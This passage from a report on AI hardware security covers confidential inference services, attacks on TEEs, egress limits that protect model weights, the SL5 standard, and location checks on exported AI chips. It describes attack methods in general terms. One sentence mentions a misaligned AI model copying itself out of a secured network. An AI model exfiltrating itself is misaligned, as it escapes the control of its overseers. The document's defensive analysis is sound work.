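In a private AI service, the user's device checks the server before sending it a prompt, much as the company in the earlier example did before sending its key.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Its servers use Apple's own chips. Apple records every production version of their software in a public log, and the user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software matches an entry in the log. Outside researchers can study the software in a test environment that Apple released.

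Apple also limits which servers can take part. When it introduced the service, Apple said that it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server, then checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors this process. Apple then issues the certificate that users' devices require. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address, so an attacker who controls one server cannot easily steer a particular person's requests to it.

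The published attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs don't apply to Apple's chips. But Apple designs the chips, writes the software and certifies the servers, so users have to trust one company for nearly everything. The checkm8 flaw in older iPhones shows that Apple's boot ROMs can also have unpatchable flaws.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs, and its main processors use an AMD-based TEE. The servers check each other's attestation before they exchange data, and a relay hides users' addresses. NCC Group, a security company that reviewed the service for Google, found that the relay's timing could reveal who had sent a request under some conditions. Google considered the risk low.

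Google's service relies on AMD's technology, so attacks on SEV-SNP may affect it, depending on which processors and updates Google uses. Google says it also protects the servers against physical theft of data. It designs much of its own hardware and guards its own buildings, which helps against outsiders. Those measures do not let users verify Google's conduct.

The AI company Cohere runs its Model Vault Encrypted service in a confidential virtual machine protected by TDX or SEV-SNP, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*. Researchers have broken both. An Intel service checks the attestation, so the cloud provider does not have to vouch for itself. However, the machine from which TEE.fail extracted a key had Intel's best status, so an independent check does not necessarily reveal a stolen key.

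A hostile host may be able to read prompts without a key. In 2026, researchers from UC San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google presented TDXRay, which reconstructed prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by TDX. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each piece of a word in a table. The host cannot read the table's encrypted entries, but it can see which 64-byte blocks of memory the tokenizer uses. It can then work out which entry each block contains and reconstruct the prompt. An earlier attack, HyperTheft (2024), used patterns in encrypted memory to recover model weights.

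### Anthropic's small trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design that protects prompts and weights. Most of the software that runs the model changes often and is too large to check completely, so Anthropic treats it as untrusted. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine. It decrypts the data, sends it to the accelerator and encrypts the results before returning them.

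The loader accepts only programs signed by an Anthropic system that checks whether several engineers have reviewed the code. When the loader's machine starts, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) records each stage of startup and signs the record. A key server checks this record and releases the decryption keys only if the machine is running the expected software with debugging turned off.

This design does not depend on the attestation keys stolen from Intel and AMD processors, but Anthropic acknowledges that it has a different weakness. Methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so Anthropic would rely on cloud companies to secure their buildings and hypervisors. A dishonest cloud operator is therefore still a threat. Anthropic described the work as early research and did not promise a product.

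Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights and prompts. The main processor would pass them on in encrypted form, so attacks such as StackWarp and DDRop would no longer expose them. NVIDIA's H100 still depends on a TEE in the main processor.

In all these designs, the customer needs assurance that nobody has stolen the key behind the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assign this guarantee to the service provider, typically a cloud company. A customer who wants attestation because they don't trust that company would therefore have to trust its guarantee.

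### How one leaked key spreads

Suppose a company's key server accepts any of 100,000 genuine chips. Each chip has its own attestation key, and each key independently has a 1-in-100,000 chance of having been stolen. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rate.

Each key has a 0.99999 chance of still being secret. The chance that all 100,000 are still secret is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one has leaked is about 63%. As in the earlier forgeries, one leaked key is enough. Keysight calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

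The company could instead keep a list of the 500 machines it rents and refuse all others. A key stolen from any of the other 99,500 chips would then be useless.

| Chips the key server accepts | Chance of at least one leak if each chip's risk is 1 in 100,000 | If each chip's risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Real leaks are not independent. Once someone publishes a method that works on one Milan processor, for example, every Milan processor is at greater risk. A determined attacker can also buy a server and extract its key, which makes the chance of a leak close to 100% if the company accepts every genuine chip. Accepting only listed chips helps even more against this attacker, because their own server is not on the list.

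The company can recognise each machine by the chip identity in an AMD report or by Intel's unique processor identifier. It has to record these identities when it knows where the machines are, and update the list whenever the provider replaces a machine. This is harder in an ordinary cloud, where a virtual machine may move between servers.

A list of machines doesn't help if the attacker controls one of them. If the company is worried about its cloud provider, the possible attacker owns all 500 machines.

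### Guarded buildings and Proof of Cloud

Guards, locked racks and cameras protect against attacks on the memory bus, since even DDRop requires a few minutes of physical access to the machine. They do not stop an intruder who reaches a server through its BMC, or an administrator who extracts a Milan seed remotely.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes using attestation to show a remote customer that a server is in a cloud provider's guarded building. When a virtual machine protected by TDX starts, both the processor and a TPM supplied by the cloud provider record the software it loads. The customer requests a signed copy of each record. Intel's certificate shows that a genuine processor signed the first, and the provider's certificate shows that one of its machines signed the second.

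An attacker might try to combine records from two computers by running the customer's virtual machine at home, renting a genuine cloud machine that loads the same software, and presenting the cloud machine's TPM record as their own. To prevent this, the researchers link the two records from inside the virtual machine and tie the TPM's signing key to the state of the host. They formally prove that this stops such combinations under their assumptions, and they built a working version on TDX servers in Google's cloud.

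The method does not yet work with SEV-SNP, because AMD's reports don't include a record of software loaded after the machine starts. The method also assumes that the cloud provider won't attack its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that an attack would damage the provider's reputation and future revenue.

That assumption is reasonable for a hospital that uses a small AI company's service and wants to know that the service runs in Google's cloud. The hospital can then trust Google's guards instead of the AI company's promise. Proof of Cloud doesn't help a developer who fears the cloud provider itself. It also can't detect an interposer that a dishonest technician has attached inside the provider's data center.

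### Limits on outgoing data

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while its answers are mostly short pieces of text. So a developer can protect the weights, even after an attacker has broken into the server, by placing a device at the edge of the network that physically cannot send data faster than a fixed rate.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the service produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per second, at about 4 bytes each. The device would have to let through 400 kilobytes per second. An attacker who took over the whole connection would need 58 days to send out the weights, and users would notice at once that their answers had stopped. If the attacker hid the weights in 5% of the traffic, sending them out would take more than three years.

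A service 100 times as busy would have to allow 40 megabytes per second, enough to send out the same weights in 14 hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about such limits. Some found them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. The limits work best for a model that a developer uses internally. For a busy public service, the developer can divide the traffic among many separate clusters, each with its own limit, so that an attacker has to break into more than one.

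No practical limit on outgoing data can stop a 32-byte encryption key from leaking. A stolen key could unlock a backup elsewhere, so the developer has to either encrypt each copy of the weights with a different key or keep every copy behind the same limit.

Limits also do little to protect a developer's research ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and notes that some ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

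### Separate vendors, new keys and old chips

Using hardware from two makers can make a system more secure or less, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose each maker's technology has a 10% chance of being broken, independent of the other. An attacker then has a 19% chance of being able to get through if the key server accepts a report from either maker, and a 1% chance if it requires reports from both.

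Layering protections from two hardware makers is easiest for data in transit. A developer can encrypt traffic between two buildings twice, with devices from different makers, so an attacker has to break both. This is harder during computation, because the weights have to be readable inside whichever chip is using them. A second maker still helps if the first maker's chips turn out to have a permanent flaw, since the developer can move its work to the second maker's chips instead of stopping it.

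Changing keys regularly protects prompts better than weights. If a service uses a new key every day, an attacker who steals one can read only that day's conversations. But an attacker who decrypts the weights once keeps the model, even if the service then changes the key. New attestation keys don't help on a Milan chip whose root seed has leaked.

At that point, the developer has to retire the chip, at least from work that depends on attestation. It can remove the chip from the key server's list immediately and still use the machine for less sensitive jobs. Retirement is cheaper if the developer already has spare capacity and software that runs on newer processors.

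### Work on the highest level

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In her May 2025 conference talk *Security*, Thiergart described her group, the SL5 Task Force, as about 40 people working to give US AI developers the option of SL5 within three years. The task force published a first draft standard in March 2026. By then it had a technical group of 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI developers.

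*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker comparable to 1,000 skilled people who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft is mainly for developers close to automating their own AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal work than for sale to customers.

Under the standard, the network has no connection to the internet. Systems that handle weights sit in separate "weight enclaves" within this network. Each enclave is in a single building and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. The buildings follow US rules for rooms that hold classified information, and sensitive areas require two people to be present.

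Under the standard, accelerators should be able to block the host from accessing their memory without relying on a TEE in the main processor, encrypt the connections between chips, and resist physical tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips don't fully meet these requirements, because their memory isolation depends on the main processor and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Developers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery and inspect critical hardware regularly, though a carefully hidden trojan could still pass these checks.

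Chip makers need years to add such features, so Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to get involved during the design stage. They also suggest a software alternative that allows accelerators to run only a small set of operations, checked to ensure that no combination of them can leak the weights.

Isolating the network makes many hardware flaws less important, because an attacker who forges an attestation report still has to reach a machine that holds the weights. Isolation doesn't remove the danger from employees and suppliers. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect poisoned training data. It also mentions that a misaligned AI model might try to copy itself out of the network, but doesn't yet include measures specific to that threat.

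*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because only governments can provide some of the necessary counterintelligence and companies have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The case for government help with counterintelligence and secure buildings is strong, but neither a government nor the chip's maker can correct a faulty boot ROM.

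### Added barrier or misplaced trust

Supporters of confidential computing see it as a way to protect both users and developers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if a developer decrypts its weights only inside a private service, a thief has to defeat the same protections that keep users' prompts secret. The essay estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. Even imperfect TEEs force a dishonest administrator to find and exploit a flaw instead of just reading the memory.

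Critics reply that companies advertise more than the hardware provides, as in the dispute over physical attacks. Many customers also struggle to validate attestation, and 84% of organisations named this as their top challenge in an IDC survey from December 2025. A customer who skips this step is trusting the provider's word, whatever hardware the provider uses.

Both arguments can be right, because the effect depends on what the customer would otherwise have done. A hospital that already sends records to an ordinary AI service gains protection by switching to one with a TEE, but a hospital that moves its records from its own building to a cloud only because of the TEE takes on new risks.

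A developer that adds a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect model weights on its own guarded servers loses little if the TEE fails, because an attacker still has to get past the other defences. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also list a more ambitious use, in which a developer installs its model on a customer's servers without letting the customer see the weights. The customer then has unlimited time alone with the hardware, and the TEE is the model's main protection. On the server processors that researchers have broken so far, a developer should do this only with models whose theft it could accept.

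## Verifying AI chips that an untrusted party owns

A developer that installs its model on a customer's servers relies on a chip to keep a secret from the chip's owner. Some lawmakers and researchers want to go further and have AI chips report on their owners. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by routing chips through other countries. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, cites a newspaper report that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of controlled NVIDIA chips into China in three months of 2025. If chips could prove their location, officials would know which ones had gone missing.

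Such reports might also support international agreements. Two rival states could agree to limit the computing used to train a model, but neither would want the other's inspectors to read its code.

### What a chip could report

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware that could prove many kinds of claims. The table lists four examples.

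| Claim | Evidence | How a dishonest owner might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is still in the permitted country | Quick, signed replies to a nearby server | Leave a copy of the chip's key behind |
| Training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing | Signed counts from every chip | Do part of the work on undeclared chips |
| A model came from a declared program and data | A signed record of what the machine loaded | Train another model on another machine |
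| The owner has a valid licence | The chip stops when the licence expires | Make the firmware skip the check |

To see how a computing limit might work, suppose 10,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. The total is about 10²⁵ calculations. Each chip would sign its own count, and trusted hardware would add the counts and confirm to the rival state only that the total was below the limit. But the owner could train partly on uncounted chips, so a computing limit also requires a reliable list of who has which chips.

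*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab on signed records of training. These records rely on the TEEs in existing servers, so someone with a stolen attestation key could also forge one.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond and about 200 km in optical fibre. No message can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be nearby.

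Suppose the US government has approved a chip for use in Singapore and has a trusted server there. The server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 1,500 km, so the chip is at most 750 km away. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or 26 through fibre.

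As in attestation, the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply, and the key identifies the chip. But the test shows only that something with the key is nearby, so an owner who has extracted the key can run the chip in Shenzhen while a cheap computer in Singapore signs the replies.

The server also has to time how long the chip takes to return its signature. If ordinary software answers the timing test and the chip signs a separate message, the owner can run the software in Singapore and forward the message to Shenzhen for the chip to sign.

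An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the verifier, if the chip's signing key is safe. A slow reply may mean that the chip was smuggled or that the network is busy. Each millisecond the chip spends calculating the signature can add 150 km to the uncertainty about its distance.

### When the owner is the attacker

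Makers of server TEEs exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they assume that someone trustworthy guards the building. That assumption fails when the chips' owner is the attacker, because the owner controls the building. The owner might be a smuggler with a warehouse or a state with its own chip laboratory, and may have years to develop an attack. Either could afford an interposer, and a state could ruin hundreds of chips to learn how to attack the rest.

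The verifier has one advantage over a cloud customer: it expects a reply from every chip on its list. An owner who wants to hide 1,000 missing chips therefore needs the keys of all 1,000, whereas an attacker can fake a confidential virtual machine with the key of a single accepted chip.

The cost per chip therefore matters, and it falls as a smuggler attacks more chips. Suppose an attack costs $5 million to develop and $500 to apply to each chip. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay $50,500 per chip, more than many AI chips are worth. A smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $1,000 per chip. A software attack like the one on AMD's Milan processors would be especially useful to a smuggler with many chips, who could run it on many machines at once.

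Of the four reasons a flaw may outlast every update, the most important for chips abroad is that nobody can force the owner to install a patch. Most owners want security updates, but an owner who is hiding something wants to keep the flaw, so even a mistake that the maker could correct in a day may last for the rest of the chip's life. A leaked key is also serious, because even a cooperative owner cannot replace it.

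Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless their owners regularly install an update, for example every three months. An owner could then leave a patchable flaw unfixed only until the next deadline. But if the part that enforces the deadline has a faulty boot ROM, the owner may be able to bypass the deadline, and no update could prevent this.

### The Chip Security Act

US Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting NVIDIA chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, from Huizenga's office, gives the vote as 42 to 0.

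The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be covered by a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, according to the definition quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The chips themselves would therefore not necessarily have to report anything. The Commerce Department would choose among these mechanisms and would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. Makers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

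The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's account that NVIDIA's representatives told him in private talks they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

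By early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker who had to approve it had agreed to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet released the final text or voted on it.

### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced optional monitoring software for data centres, now called Fleet Intelligence. A program on each server sends information about its GPUs to an NVIDIA service but cannot change the GPUs' settings. The time messages take to reach NVIDIA's servers also indicates which country a chip is in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

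NVIDIA has since moved towards requiring the software. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that new cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to use it to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November, NVIDIA said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA did not disclose any penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

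Fleet Intelligence can request signed evidence of identity and firmware from a GPU, and an NVIDIA service checks it daily or on demand. However, NVIDIA supports this only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. On Hopper chips such as the H100, the verifier has to trust a program on a computer that the owner controls. NVIDIA has published the program's source code, so owners can see what it collects, but a dishonest owner could also modify it to send false data. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the signed evidence is available only for systems not in confidential mode.

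Even on newer chips, it is unclear whether the signature protects the location estimate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The software should help honest companies track their chips and may expose careless smugglers, but there is little reason to expect it to stop an owner willing to falsify the data.

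A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country over the internet without importing any. Separate US rules on this kind of remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

### Kill switches and the H20

China has treated location tracking as a security threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US export restrictions. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that NVIDIA could track its chips and disable them remotely. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

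Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The regulator relied on unnamed experts, which is weak evidence that the H20 has a backdoor. But outsiders cannot fully check NVIDIA's denial either, because much of the firmware in its GPUs is secret.

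In August 2025, NVIDIA argued against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls a hardware kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" that hostile actors could exploit. NVIDIA compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that system, and its backdoor made users distrust it.

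NVIDIA contrasted kill switches with optional software that customers control, but this contrast became less convincing once NVIDIA required Fleet Intelligence for some customers. The cause of Spectre remains in new processors, although NVIDIA presented Spectre and Meltdown as risks that governments and industry had worked together to eliminate. Its persistence supports NVIDIA's own warning that a hardware flaw can be permanent.

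The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says that without location checks the United States must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages buyers to choose Chinese chips, or allow more exports and accept more smuggling. It also says that checks based on signal delay protect owners' privacy.

NVIDIA's objection applies much more strongly to remote shutdown than to location checks. For a location check, a chip can sign a random number without accepting any command to turn itself off. A flaw in the check may let the owner lie about the chip's location, or let a stranger learn roughly where it is. A flaw in a shutdown mechanism might let a stranger stop thousands of chips at once, including those in hospitals. A licence that expires creates a similar danger, because whoever controls renewals can stop the chips by refusing to renew it.

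Intel's management engine shows that this concern is realistic. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* cites it as an existing processor similar to the supervisors proposed for AI chips, one that Intel has used to deter theft and license features. It also has a boot ROM flaw that Intel cannot correct. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone may not be enough against terrorists who are indifferent to punishment or powerful states that can resist it. This is a good reason to study enforcement, but it doesn't make a permanent flaw in the enforcement mechanism less dangerous.

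### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The design puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that can read the data entering and leaving the chip. This processor checks the owner's claims and signs the results without revealing the data. It could also enforce rules set by the owner, a government or a group of states. The design would be public so that rivals could look for backdoors.

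The enclosure is supposed to stop the owner from altering the hardware or copying its keys. *Technical Options* compares several types:

- A tamper-evident enclosure shows visible damage after someone opens it, but this helps only if an inspector later looks at it.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt and erases the keys or disables the chip.
- A third type calculates a key from tiny physical features of the enclosure itself. Drilling a hole changes those features, so the chip can no longer recover the key or sign anything.

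Any enclosure that reacts automatically to tampering has to withstand heat and ageing without false alarms, yet still detect a careful attack. If 0.1% of 100,000 chips erased their keys by mistake each year, owners would have to repair or replace 100 chips a year. Replacing them all at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would also protect the connections between chips, but technicians would have to open it to replace a faulty part.

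Electricity also has to enter the enclosure, so voltage attacks like those on AMD's processors might work without breaking the seal. *Technical Options* mentions one defence, which is to repeat important checks so that a single disturbance is not enough to bypass them.

The guarantee processor could contain a backdoor. To reduce this risk, *Technical Options* suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, there is about a 0.7% chance that at least two are compromised. If all three had to agree before the AI chip could run, a single compromised processor could stop it, and there is about a 14% chance that at least one is compromised.

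Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure. The design is required to resist attacks by states, but they have not demonstrated that it can.

### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips. NVIDIA already checks some customers' sites after delivery. But US prosecutors allege that one smuggling network used replica servers to fool inspectors, Exame reports. The network's intermediary bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and allegedly diverted $510 million worth of them to China in a few weeks in 2025.

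An inspector who has each GPU sign a new random number would recognise a replica, unless the owner had copied the missing GPU's key. Inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 5% of the GPUs in a large data centre are missing, checking 60 chosen at random from the official list gives about a 95% chance of noticing. The inspectors must choose the GPUs themselves and start immediately, or the owner can move genuine ones into place.

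Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is sound because an owner who knows the inspection date could bring chips back for the day. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules if the law's final text allows it.

### Devices outside the chip

The verifier can also measure a chip's activity from outside, using devices it trusts more than the chip. Network cards are one option, because they carry the traffic between servers when many chips train a model together. Amazon already fits its own network cards to some NVIDIA systems, so the card and the GPU can come from different makers. *Technical Options* also considers using the plug-in module that holds the management controller in some newer servers.

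A power meter is simpler. Suppose each GPU uses 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and an owner claims that all 1,000 GPUs in a building are idle. Together they should use 100 kilowatts, so a reading of 400 kilowatts would suggest that about half are working. Power use may also give clues about the type of work, though an owner could try to disguise it.

External devices have to monitor everything relevant, but an owner might evade them by connecting the chips through another cable, supplying unmetered electricity or feeding them false data. A plug-in device that reads GPU memory could detect more, but current confidential modes block other companies' devices from reading it. Inspectors would still need to check the cables and seals.

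| Approach | What existed by late 2026 | What remained a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | NVIDIA's software on more than 100,000 GPUs | Checks that withstand an owner who attacks the hardware |
| Inspections | NVIDIA's visits after delivery | Random inspections required by US law |
| Signed training records | Early tools based on existing TEEs | Automatic checks of large training runs that protect trade secrets |
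| flexHEG | A prototype that measures power use | A guarantee processor and enclosure that withstand attacks by states |
| External monitors | Network cards, control modules and power meters for ordinary use | Monitors that rival states trust to verify an agreement |

The main advantage of an external monitor is that inspectors can replace it. If someone finds a flaw in its boot ROM or steals its key, inspectors can install a corrected device without replacing the much more expensive AI chips. They still need access to the building, so this works for an owner who has agreed to inspections but not for a smuggler with an undiscovered data centre.
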